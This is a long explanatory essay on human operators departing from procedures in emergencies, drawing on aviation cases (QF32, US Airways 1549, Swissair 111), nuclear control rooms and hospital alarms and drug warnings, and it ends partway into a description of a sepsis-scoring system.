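On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc burst in engine 2, the inner engine on the left wing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the damage in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). Fragments pierced the wing and a fuel tank and cut wiring in the wing and belly. The aircraft lost one hydraulic system and its fuel transfer system, and the crew could not shut down engine 1. Firefighters had to use foam to stop it, about three hours after landing.

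The first checklist, for an overheating turbine, required the crew to set engine 2 to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, and then ECAM returned to the overheat message and restarted the 30-second count. The crew shut the engine down and discharged both of its fire extinguishers, but got no confirmation that either had worked. The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle near Singapore while they dealt with the messages. They told controllers this would take about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50.

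The captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016) that ECAM had given the crew more than 120 checklists. HindSight (2019), an air traffic safety magazine, reports around 100 in the air and 20 on the ground, whereas a pilot in a simulator might do four. A hundred checklists in 50 minutes would be one every 30 seconds, yet the crew once kept the fuel diagram on screen for eight minutes, so many checklists must have been very short or have come up later in the flight. The count may also include repeats, because ECAM brought back completed fuel checklists when the crew reset the fuel computer.

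The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and recorded over the start of the emergency during the long wait on the ground, so nobody has a recording of what the pilots said as they worked. The ATSB reconstructed the sequence from the crew's memories and the recorded times when each system diagram appeared on screen.

### A step the crew delayed and a step it refused

About nine minutes after the burst, the pilots saw an upcoming message about the yellow hydraulic system. This puzzled them, because engines 3 and 4 on the undamaged right wing powered that system. They began to wonder whether ECAM was faulty. The checklist step was to switch off engine 4's hydraulic pumps, which would leave a working system with less in reserve. In a question published in *Technical*, a post on the captain's website (de Crespigny, 2015), a reader recalls an interview in which the captain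 described asking everybody to think for a few seconds before anyone pressed the button.

The pilots' knowledge of the aircraft gave them good reason to doubt the message. To check it, they called up the engine and hydraulic diagrams and discussed them for some time. They concluded that ECAM was probably working and carried out the step. Recorded data confirm that they opened both diagrams at about this point and later switched off the pumps.

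The crew treated the fuel checklists differently. They had started a fuel transfer as part of the engine-failure procedure. Later the second officer went into the cabin to inspect the damage, and a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger showed him a leak on the tail-camera picture. From the lower deck, the second officer saw fuel streaming from the left wing in a trail about half a metre wide. When more fuel messages came up, the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they could not be sure the fuel system was intact.

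The refusal made sense because fuel pumped into a holed tank could leak away for good. Leaving the fuel where it was risked unbalancing the aircraft, but the crew could feel any imbalance through the controls and could still change their minds. It is unclear whether the decision affected the outcome, because the burst had disabled the fuel transfer system and another attempt might have moved no fuel.

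Replying to a reader in *QF32 Book*, de Crespigny (2012) wrote that the crew had doubted many fuel and hydraulic checklists and that many were wrong. His first rule was never to act on a single indication, so before each checklist the crew looked for signs of the same problem in related systems. In *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015), he suggests that some sensors could not distinguish a broken circuit from a reading of zero, and that ECAM therefore applied its logic to false data.

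Airbus disagreed, telling the ATSB that every message matched an actual condition of the aircraft and was therefore valid. Both could be partly right, since a message can correctly report a fault while its checklist calls for a remedy that works only if the pipes and tanks are intact. But Airbus's own analysis supports the captain on a related point, because one monitoring system had registered an electrical contactor as closed when it had physically opened. Airbus planned new software for 2014 to prevent such errors. In 2013 it also released an ECAM upgrade that drew more attention to whether the tail fuel tank was available.

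The ATSB concluded that the Qantas 32 crew had managed the emergency "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". The flight is therefore a weak example of pilots abandoning the checklist. The crew questioned many steps, but the investigators' account describes only one clear refusal to carry one out.

### Asking what still worked

By the time the crew had worked through the messages, they knew of more failures than anyone could keep in mind. De Crespigny told HindSight that he had no mental space left and that his "mental model of the aircraft had failed". ECAM mostly deals with one fault at a time, so it could not assess the combined effect of the failures for him. It did not predict, for example, whether the pilots could keep control of an aircraft that had lost 65% of its roll control and had three fuel imbalances, each outside its limits.

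He therefore stopped counting failures and asked which systems still worked. Flight Safety Australia traces the idea to Gene Kranz, the NASA flight director during Apollo 13 in 1970. After an oxygen tank ruptured, Kranz told his team to stop worrying about what had gone wrong and focus on what was still working in the spacecraft.

This made the problem smaller. A crew with 100 faults would have to consider how each might affect the others, and there are 4,950 possible pairs. The list of things an aircraft must do to land is much shorter: respond to its controls, fly slowly enough, lower its wheels and stop before the end of the runway. The crew can test some of these in the air without knowing the cause of every fault.

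The recorded data fit this account. After clearing the messages, the crew spent almost half an hour studying the system diagrams to learn what was damaged and what they could still use. The captain then flew the aircraft by hand to see how it responded, and tested it again each time he changed its configuration for landing. The crew lowered the wheels by gravity. At first they had trouble getting a landing distance from the computer because so many systems had failed, but they eventually found the runway was long enough. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end.

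An A380 needs only two pilots, but this flight had five in the cockpit: the captain, the first officer, a relief pilot, a captain training to examine other pilots, and the senior captain supervising him. The captain and first officer handled the checklists, while the others made announcements, spoke to the cabin crew and looked at the damage.

The ATSB thought that a crew of two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, though they might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks. It did not think safety would have suffered. This may be a little optimistic about the fuel decision. Cabin crew saw the wing damage straight after the burst and tried to call the captain, but the pilots did not answer. The pilots learned about the leak because they could spare someone to go and look.

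### A dual-engine checklist at 3,000 feet

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of birds after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust, and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board got out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2010).

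The airline's handbook had a three-part checklist for the failure of both engines. It suited a failure at cruising altitude, where pilots have time to try restarting the engines and can dive to reach the best speed for doing so. This aircraft never got above about 3,060 feet. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the first officer began the first part of the checklist, but both pilots realised they were too slow for the best chance of a restart and too low to gain the speed by diving.

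The NTSB found that the checklist did not fully apply to the crew's situation, but that it was the most suitable one in the handbook and that the airline's procedures supported using it. It also thought the pilots would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for a low-altitude failure.

The captain did one step early, starting the auxiliary power unit (APU) before he asked for the checklist. The APU is a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity without the main engines. Pilots fly an A320 through computers that need electricity. With a power source that did not depend on the failing engines, the computers could keep all their protections, including those that stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, which mattered during a slow glide towards water. The checklist left the APU until later, and the crew ran out of time before they could finish the checklist.

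The early start clearly helped, but it is harder to say whether people would have died without it. An A320 also has batteries and a small emergency turbine driven by the airflow, so the pilots would still have had basic instruments and some control.

Starting the APU was a safe step to take on judgement alone. The captain could have switched it off if the engines had recovered. He did not need to know exactly what was wrong with the engines, only that the aircraft might soon need another source of electricity.

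The NTSB treated the order of checklist steps as a design problem. It asked for guidelines on where to put critical items, such as starting the APU, in emergency checklists. It also wanted checklists to include exits, so that crews would not get stuck in one that did not apply. In two further recommendations, it called on manufacturers to write a checklist for a dual-engine failure at low altitude and on regulators to make airlines use it. A captain who knows the aircraft well may start the APU without being told, but a less experienced one would benefit from seeing the step near the top of the list.

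### Whether Swissair flight 111 could have landed

On 2 September 1998, a Swissair MD-11 was flying from New York to Geneva with 229 people on board when the pilots noticed an unusual smell. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* gives the following sequence. Two rows come from a later calculation.

| Time after first smell (min:s) | Event |
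|---|---|
| 3:37 | Pilots report smoke and ask to divert, naming Boston |
| 3:40 | *Best moment to begin an emergency descent to Halifax (calculated)* |
| 4:58 | Pilots choose Halifax, which is much closer |
| 10:16 | Pilots decide to dump fuel before landing |
| 13:31 | Autopilot disconnects and other systems begin to fail |
| 14:04 | Pilots declare an emergency |
| 15:03 | Flight recorders stop |
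| 15:39 | *Earliest possible arrival over the runway (calculated)* |
| 20:40 | Aircraft hits the sea |

Everyone on board died. People who cite the crash as a warning against following procedure argue that the pilots should have ignored fuel and checklists and landed at once.

The TSB's *Associated links (A98H0003)* explains how the agency tested this idea. The manufacturer flew an emergency descent in a simulator, and it took about 12 minutes from cruising altitude to the runway threshold. Investigators then used the recorded winds to find the best point to begin such a descent straight to the runway, which the aircraft reached three seconds after the pilots first reported smoke. If the pilots had begun later, they would have had to circle to lose height, and beginning earlier would not have got them there sooner because they would have come down too far from the airport.

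Even then, the aircraft would have reached the runway more than two minutes after its systems began to fail and 36 seconds after the recorders stopped. The TSB concluded in its summary of the investigation that the pilots could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had set out to do so when they first reported smoke.

This conclusion rests partly on judgement. The aircraft stayed in the air for five minutes after its earliest possible arrival time, so someone was perhaps still controlling it. But to land, the pilots would have had to fly an approach to an unfamiliar airport at night, with a fire above the cockpit and instruments failing. Shortly before the recorders stopped, the first officer said that his side was all dark. The calculation is also based on the generous assumption that the pilots would have begun an emergency descent almost immediately, towards an airport they had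 not yet considered.

The aircraft's weight alone would not have ruled out a landing. It exceeded the normal landing limits, but the captain could disregard them in a declared emergency under Swissair's manual. With full flaps, an undamaged MD-11 of that weight needed 8,200 feet of runway, including a safety margin, and Halifax had 8,800. The pilots could therefore have skipped the fuel dump, but the best moment to descend had passed more than six minutes before they decided on it.

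The crew also does not fit the description of pilots absorbed in working through a checklist. The TSB found no sign that they had completed any step of the checklist for air-conditioning smoke, though the recorder would not have shown the first one. The first recorded step from the other smoke checklist came about 13 minutes after the smell, and the crew had spent most of that time preparing to land.

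Their main error was thinking that the smoke came from the air conditioning, which airlines regarded as a minor threat, when insulation was burning above the ceiling. No detector covered that space, and people cannot reliably tell one kind of smoke from another by smell or sight. Both pilots were instructors, and the captain taught the smoke checklist in the simulator. But in simulator training the smoke usually cleared once pilots took the right steps, so they had little chance to learn what an uncontrolled fire was like. The TSB thought other crews would probably have made the same judgement.

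We therefore cannot conclude from Swissair 111 that a bolder crew would have saved the aircraft, but the accident is better evidence that the procedures were poor. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin usually took 20 to 30 minutes and left landing until the last item. Swissair's manual told pilots to land at the nearest emergency airport if such smoke was "persistent", which encouraged them to wait to see whether it continued. A crew with a slower fire or a closer airport could have followed those instructions and lost a real chance to land.

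### What made the departures more than guesses

The Qantas, US Airways and Swissair crews all knew their aircraft well. But the Qantas pilots could find out more easily than the Swissair crew whether they were wrong, and the US Airways captain chose a step that would do little harm if he was wrong.

| | Qantas 32 | US Airways 1549 | Swissair 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 hour 50 minutes in the air | About 3½ minutes | About 13 minutes from the first smell until systems failed |
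| Ways to test a judgement | Related instruments, a look at the wing, flying by hand | Speed and altitude showed that a restart was unlikely | None for a fire above the ceiling |
| If the judgement was wrong | Land at Singapore straight away | Switch off the APU | Too late to land |

The Qantas crew had time partly because they protected it. De Crespigny told Flight Safety Australia that every ten minutes they checked the fuel and reconsidered whether to continue with the checklists or land. They had also asked controllers for a holding area within 30 nautical miles of the airport, so that they could stop working through the messages and land. After landing, they took the same approach to getting the passengers off. Fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, but firefighters had the danger under control, so the crew had everyone leave by stairs on the other side. Flight attendants stood ready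 at the other doors in case they needed the escape slides.

The US Airways captain could not test much in three and a half minutes, but he could tell which steps would do little harm if he was wrong. Starting the auxiliary power unit (APU) was one of them. Refusing a fuel transfer after a few seconds' thought would have been much riskier.

The Swissair pilots could not test their diagnosis or easily recover if it was wrong. In that position, it is safer to assume that smoke means fire and start for the nearest airport while looking for the source. Doing so would not have saved the Swissair flight, but it would give other crews a better chance. An unnecessary diversion adds some risk, especially at an unfamiliar airport, but much less than a fire in the air, and the pilots can stop hurrying once they have found a harmless cause. Dekker's warning about adapting without enough knowledge applies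 here to the decision to slow down, which was the crew's own judgement rather than a checklist step.

Good tests can still miss something important. De Crespigny defended the long flight in HindSight but said that a crew with a fire would probably make a different decision. His own aircraft had a brief flash fire, started when a fragment of the disc passed through a fuel tank in the left wing. It went out because conditions in the tank could not sustain it. Staying in the air was reasonable given what the crew knew, but they were also lucky.

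## Control-room crews in nuclear power plants

Operators of a nuclear power plant cannot look inside the reactor, so they have to judge from instruments whether enough water covers the fuel. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a crew misjudged this and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. The industry then rewrote its emergency procedures so that crews could respond safely without first working out what had gone wrong. In simulator tests published in 1994, crews still met faults that the new procedures did not cover. Most coped well, but some skipped a step they needed, and others waited for an instruction when they could have used their own judgement.

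### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a pressurised water reactor, in which water in a closed loop carries heat from the core to steam generators and boils separate water there to drive the turbine. The loop water is at 500 to 600°F and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure, an arrangement that Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) compares to a pressure cooker. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure steady.

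Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling loop rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should. The valve then stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, reports that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of what its cooling system held.

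The crew had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the one for the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The pressurizer gauge was probably correct, as Physics Today noted in 1980, but it showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water.

| Condition | Level in the pressurizer | Pressure |
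|---|---|---|
| Too much water in the loop | Rises | Rises |
| Leak from a pipe in the loop | Falls | Falls |
| Leak from the top of the pressurizer | Rises once water boils elsewhere in the loop | Falls |

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the loop. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* explains that the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared the plant was "going solid". When a plant goes solid, water fills the pressurizer and leaves no steam to cushion pressure changes, which could then damage the pipes. The commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

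Other investigators therefore blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the crew had kept the cooling on, but did not think this explained why they had turned it down. The regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks, in which the water level falls, and training had taught operators to keep the level within limits. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* likewise argues that the crew erred only after the plant had moved outside the conditions people understood at the time. According to Physics Today, however, the falling pressure at a constant coolant temperature should have alerted the crew to a leak. The evidence was certainly available, but the crew had never had the practice with feedback needed to develop reliable intuition.

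They also had to find it among more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

The temperature of the relief valve's drain pipe should have been easier to interpret. Under one of the plant's emergency procedures, a reading of 200°F indicated that the valve was open. The crew saw readings of about 230°F, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. They dismissed the readings because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and the pipe usually ran hot. Like the captain at Mount Salak, they knew of a fault that could explain the warning and stopped looking for other explanations. Closing a backup valve would have done little harm, and they could have reopened it if they were wrong. Cutting the emergency cooling was consistent with their training, but ignoring the hot pipe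 departed from procedure, and their knowledge of the plant's faults made it seem reasonable.

A relief valve had already stuck open in the same way on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling when the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes they recognised the leak and closed the backup valve, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake could cause a serious accident in other circumstances, and urged them to send operators clear instructions. The crew at Three Mile Island had not received any such instructions when the valve stuck there, thirteen months after the memo.

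### Procedures that start from symptoms

In 1979 emergency procedures were mostly event-based. Each covered one kind of accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a loss of coolant, and operators had to identify the accident before they could choose the right procedure. A crew with the wrong diagnosis could follow the wrong procedure perfectly. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had plants adopt symptom-based procedures, in which operators respond to measured conditions whatever has caused them. They work roughly like this:

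1. After an emergency shutdown, the crew always opens the same first procedure.
2. Each step gives a reading to check. A second column gives the action to take if the reading is not as expected.
3. Certain readings are the signal to move to another procedure.
4. Meanwhile, a crew member monitors a few critical safety functions, such as core cooling. If one reaches its "red" level, the crew leaves the current procedure and restores that function first.

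Westinghouse, another reactor manufacturer, worked with plant owners to develop a version in which a crew may start to reduce emergency cooling only if the pressure is stable or rising and the pressurizer holds enough water. Under this rule, a crew with the readings from Three Mile Island would have had to leave the pumps running, even if nobody suspected that the valve was stuck open.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody still has to foresee which combinations of readings may occur. Several faults at once can produce a combination for which the prescribed step is wrong or no step exists.

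### Four accidents in a simulator

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined whether crews with such procedures still needed to understand what was happening. Operators might only have to read each step and carry it out, or they might also have to explain the plant's behaviour for themselves and judge whether the steps suited it.

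The researchers used full training simulators at two plants, with 11 crews at each. Most crews had four or five members, including a supervising operator who read out the procedure, a shift supervisor who approved actions, and a technical advisor. Each plant ran one version of a coolant leak and one version of an accident in which the steam generators lost their water supply. The researchers analysed videos of 38 runs.

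| Simulated accident | Runs | Where the procedures fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leaks into a low-pressure system and bursts a pipe in the auxiliary building | 11 | Crews had to identify and isolate the leak, with no instructions on how |
| Coolant leaks into the same system and then into a second cooling system | 9 | Eight crews could not reach the relevant procedure by following the steps |
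| The steam generators lose their water supply and a relief valve leaks | 8 | Nothing on the leak, and only a vague caution on starting emergency cooling |
| The same two faults, but the crew restores the water supply | 10 | Some of the later steps would undo the repair |

Because the researchers designed these accidents so that the procedures would not quite fit, the study cannot show how often this happens in real plants.

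The first leak was hard to locate because its early signs suggested an ordinary leak inside the reactor's containment building. Five crews noticed a pressure alarm from the low-pressure system before the burst, and four of them identified the problem from that system's pressure readings. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four identified the problem only after a telephone call from an instructor playing an operator in the auxiliary building. Another crew traced the pipes on a diagram and closed a valve to test one possible source. When the leak continued, they checked the alarm printout and found the alarm they had missed. The sixth crew never identified the problem. By the end, eight of the 11 crews had an explanation that accounted for all the symptoms.

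Ten crews considered closing a valve to cut off the low-pressure system, although no step in their procedure called for it. Six closed it straight away. Before doing so, one of these crews noted that the pumps were off, so closing the valve would do no harm, and another noted that they could reopen it. Three of the four crews that waited said they did so because they had no written guidance. Closing the valve was easy to reverse, as was the US Airways captain's early start of his auxiliary power unit.

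In the second leak, one crew got stuck repeating the same steps. When the emergency pumps were on, the pressure rose slightly, which was the signal to turn to the procedure for stopping them. Once the pumps were off, the pressure fell, which was the signal to go back and restart them. The technical advisor realised that this could continue indefinitely when the plant needed to be cooled down. He suggested leaving the pumps off so that the crew could get past the step where they kept turning back. An expert on the Westinghouse guidelines thought it better to restart the pumps and ignore the signal to stop them. Either way, the crew had to depart from the written steps to make progress.

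Another supervising operator found a mistake in the procedure. Under its literal wording, a normal radiation reading meant that he should turn to the instructions for a burst steam-generator tube. He told the shift supervisor that he was going to deviate from the procedure, explained why and got approval. The plant later corrected the wording.

Understanding the plant also helped crews to follow procedures. In the two accidents with a lost water supply, three crews missed an instruction to switch to another procedure. Each discovered the error two steps later, when it reached an action that made no sense in the circumstances.

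### Waiting for permission and skipping a step

The accidents with a lost water supply included a fault much like the one at Three Mile Island. A relief valve on the pressurizer leaked although its indicator showed it as closed, and the water level in the pressurizer eventually rose while the pressure fell. In the first version, five of the eight crews identified a leak from the top of the pressurizer, and four of them closed the backup valve. The fifth crew's supervising operator refused to close it because he might not be able to open it again. The other three crews saw the level rise but did not identify the leak.

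The crews also had to decide whether to start emergency cooling. They had earlier blocked its automatic start, as the procedure required. According to a caution next to that step, they might have to start it manually "if conditions degrade". The researchers kept the leak going in most runs, even after a crew had closed the backup valve, and conditions did degrade. Steam formed in the reactor vessel, and in one run the water level there fell to 76%. Six crews discussed starting emergency cooling, but only one decided to do it.

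Starting it was not obviously right, because it could have delayed the recovery of the steam generators' water supply. But few crews weighed the two risks. In the debriefing, six of the eight said they had thought they must wait for an explicit threshold, which for poor core cooling was a water level of 40%. The runs ended long before the level fell that far, so nobody knows whether they would have waited. They had permission to use their judgement but did not recognise it, so the rule they thought they had to follow was partly imagined. In Dekker's terms, they were at risk of failing by following a rule too rigidly.

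In the second version, crews restored the water supply by an unusual route and then had to resume their earlier procedure. One of its steps was to close the valves they had just opened. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. Westinghouse had warned in its guidance that operators might need to use judgement here to avoid undoing a repair.

A later step, which was harder to judge, required crews to start emergency cooling if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. All seven crews that reached this step had lower pressure, but they all skipped it. They reasoned that they had caused the drop by cooling the plant, and that emergency cooling might make them lose the water supply again. Five of the crews were right, but in the other two runs the relief valve was still leaking and the plant needed emergency cooling.

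All seven crews made the same decision whether or not there was a leak, so the decision is not evidence that they could tell the difference. The useful judgement mostly came earlier, when five of the ten crews in this version suspected the leaking valve and closed the backup. Three others closed it as a matter of routine, and two did not close it. Strictly following the procedure was not reliable either. One crew started emergency cooling as soon as the pressurizer level fell below the written limit, although there was no leak.

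Some crews checked carefully before they departed from the procedure. In one, the technical advisor looked at the pump seals, the containment pressure and the radiation monitors for any other sign of a leak. In another, the supervising operator agreed that emergency cooling would not help, but he worried about the personal consequences of departing from procedure, saying "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble here." He asked a colleague to watch the pressurizer level and said the crew would start the cooling if they could not maintain it. The level recovered. Setting this condition was a sensible way to limit the harm if the crew was wrong.

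Crews also differed in how they organised the work. In the two leak accidents, some crews divided into two groups, one to continue with the emergency procedures and one to look for the leak, while others alternated between the two jobs. Roth and colleagues found that the divided crews reached the cooldown procedure after 33 minutes on average, and the others after 52 minutes. The crews chose their own methods, so better crews may have been more likely to divide the work.

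Crews also benefited from a second opinion. In the first leak accident, three crews replaced an implausible explanation with a better one, and each time the better one came from someone who hadn't proposed the original. The closing of the backup valve at Three Mile Island is usually credited to a shift supervisor who had just arrived to help.

The study had no comparison group of crews told to follow every step literally, so it cannot show how much judgement improved the results overall. It is still unusually direct evidence, given that the NRC (2022) acknowledged that much of its guidance on human factors came from research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from experiments in a nuclear setting.

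### How operators adapt their alarms

Crews spend nearly all their time on ordinary shifts, when there is no emergency. For *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) observed operators at two plants with different control rooms and found that the hard part was picking out the signals that mattered from the many present. At any time some equipment is out of service for maintenance or testing, so an alarm may be lit for a reason that everybody already knows. This finding differs from the common assumption, described by Roth in *Finishing the Interface Design*, that these shifts are placid and that operators mainly have to stay alert for a rare signal.

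Operators dealt with this by changing what the control room showed them. They could reset an alarm's limit so that it sounded as a reminder when a tank they were filling reached the right level. Some left the door of a chart recorder open to remind themselves and their colleagues to watch it. These habits reduce meaningless changes and make important ones stand out. But they depend on good communication, because an operator on the next shift who does not know about a changed limit may misunderstand the alarm or its silence.

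The crew at Three Mile Island had made a similar adjustment in their heads. They had come to accept a hot drain pipe as normal but had not decided what new temperature would worry them. If somebody had measured the usual temperature and set a temporary alarm a little above it, the reading of 285°F would have stood out.

### The legal right to depart

Section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the US federal regulations allows a nuclear plant to break some of its own rules in an emergency, and section 50.54(y) specifies who must approve this. Section 91.3 of Title 14 gives pilots a similar but broader power.

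| | Nuclear plant (50.54(x) and (y)) | Aircraft (91.3) |
|---|---|---|
| What people may depart from | Licence conditions and technical specifications | Any of the general operating and flight rules in the same part of the regulations |
| When | In an emergency, if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety | In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action |
| Limits | The action must be reasonable, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent | Only as far as the emergency requires |
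| Who decides | At least a licensed senior operator must approve beforehand | The pilot in command |
| Reporting | To the NRC within an hour, then in writing within 60 days | In writing, if the FAA asks |

Technical specifications set the limits and conditions under which a plant may operate. They generally also require the plant to implement written emergency procedures, so skipping a step in a procedure may fall under the rule too.

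Because the rule says "immediately apparent", an operator who chooses a reasonable action does not break it merely because an engineer later finds a permitted action that would have worked. The approval requirement gives someone with more training a chance to object. A control-room crew often has time for this, although a pilot may not. The requirement does not guarantee an independent check. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure, and the senior operator may well have proposed it.

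Part 53, a newer set of rules for licensing reactors, contains the same permission. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still requires that the action be urgent and that there be no permitted alternative. It also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve the action, so at some plants the approver need not be a senior operator.

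## Nurses, doctors and hospital alerts

Hospital staff respond to alerts all day, and they depart from the prescribed response so often that researchers can count the departures and check them against patients' records. Reactor crews seldom face real emergencies, so researchers have to study them in simulators. In one study of drug warnings, reviewers judged 68% of doctors' overrides appropriate, and in another, 29%. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of warning.

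### Bedside monitors

A bedside monitor tracks measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when one of them leaves a set range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts the average at 150–400 alarms a day for each intensive-care patient. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* gives 950–987, or about 40 an hour. At the higher rate, a nurse with two patients would get a new alarm about every 45 seconds.

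Estimates of the share of hospital alarms that are false range from 15% to 99.5%, partly because researchers asked different questions. For one of the more careful counts, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care. Nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that about 89% were false.

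| What researchers counted | Share of alarms |
|---|---|
| False alarms of all kinds, in one study | 15.3% |
| False alarms for abnormal heart rhythms (Drew and colleagues) | About 89% |
| False alarms from monitors, range across several studies | 86–99.5% |
| Intensive-care alarms that called for action | Less than 23% |

An alarm can be accurate and still need no response. For example, a patient's oxygen level may drop below the limit and recover within seconds. The international standard for medical alarms therefore calls an alarm actionable only if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent the patient from getting worse. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet this test. A nurse who does not respond to an alarm has often judged it harmless rather than false. Such alarms are similar to the "unnecessary"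 car warnings that Lees and Lee described.

Hospitals call the cry-wolf effect alarm fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015) and found that the nurses responded more slowly when more alarms needing no action had sounded in the previous two hours. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* and concluded that frequent alarms harmed nurses' work and put patients at risk.

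A slower response can also be a quick check rather than a sign of fatigue. A nurse may wait ten seconds to see whether a reading recovers, and most will. The delay becomes dangerous when the nurse waits on every alarm, including the few that mean a patient's heart has stopped.

Some patients have died after staff missed an alarm, but the total is uncertain. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites FDA counts of 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 and 73 in four months of 2010. These counts may include deaths involving a broken monitor or a badly chosen alarm limit, as well as deaths in which a nurse ignored a true alarm, and they may omit deaths that were never reported to the FDA. The Joint Commission,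 which accredits American hospitals, still found the evidence strong enough to make safer alarms one of its national goals for 2014.

### Drug warnings

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's record. It may warn that the drug interacts with another drug the patient is taking, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning.

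Doctors override most medication warnings. To judge whether the overrides were right, researchers take a sample, read the patients' records and assess each override against written criteria. Nanji and colleagues (2018) did this in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, using three years of alerts from an American teaching hospital. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interaction warnings in primary care between 2009 and 2011, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in an English hospital for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*.

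| Warnings | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Several types, American inpatients (Nanji and colleagues) | 73% | About 60% |
| Drug interactions, American primary care | 60% | 68% of 496 reviewed |
| Kidney warnings, outpatients | 78% | 29% of 289 reviewed |
| Several types, English cardiology wards (Bell and colleagues) | 69% of 199 | Not part of the observed count |

A high override rate is weak evidence that doctors are making mistakes. Nanji and colleagues found that nearly all overrides of warnings about duplicate drugs were appropriate, but hardly any overrides of kidney warnings were. If the reviewed sample in the outpatient study was typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 55% of all the kidney warnings in that study.

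In most of the appropriate kidney overrides, the patient's kidney function had dipped briefly below the drug's limit or was fluctuating around it. The software applied a fixed limit, whereas a doctor who had seen earlier results could recognise a passing change. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides of interaction warnings that reviewers found, 45 raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 the risk of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the nervous system) and 26 the risk of heart damage. The reviewers' figures do not show how many patients came to harm.

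The primary-care reviewers also sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so their 68% figure may not hold for doctors in general. In the kidney study, frequent overriders had only slightly fewer appropriate overrides than other prescribers.

Prescribers who had seen more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who had seen fewer. The cry-wolf effect could explain this difference, but doctors who see many kidney warnings probably also treat more people with kidney disease. They may know enough about those patients' kidneys to be right to exceed the software's limits. The study can't show which explanation is correct, but the low share of overrides that were appropriate makes it harder to believe that expertise explains the difference.

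### From a sepsis score to an order

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection starts to damage its own organs. Prompt treatment with fluids and antibiotics saves lives, so hospitals use software to look for early signs. The most widely studied product comes from Epic Systems, a company that supplies electronic health records. Its sepsis model works roughly like this:

1. Every 15 minutes, the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 based on data in the record.
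2. The hospital sets a threshold. When a score exceeds it, the system alerts staff.
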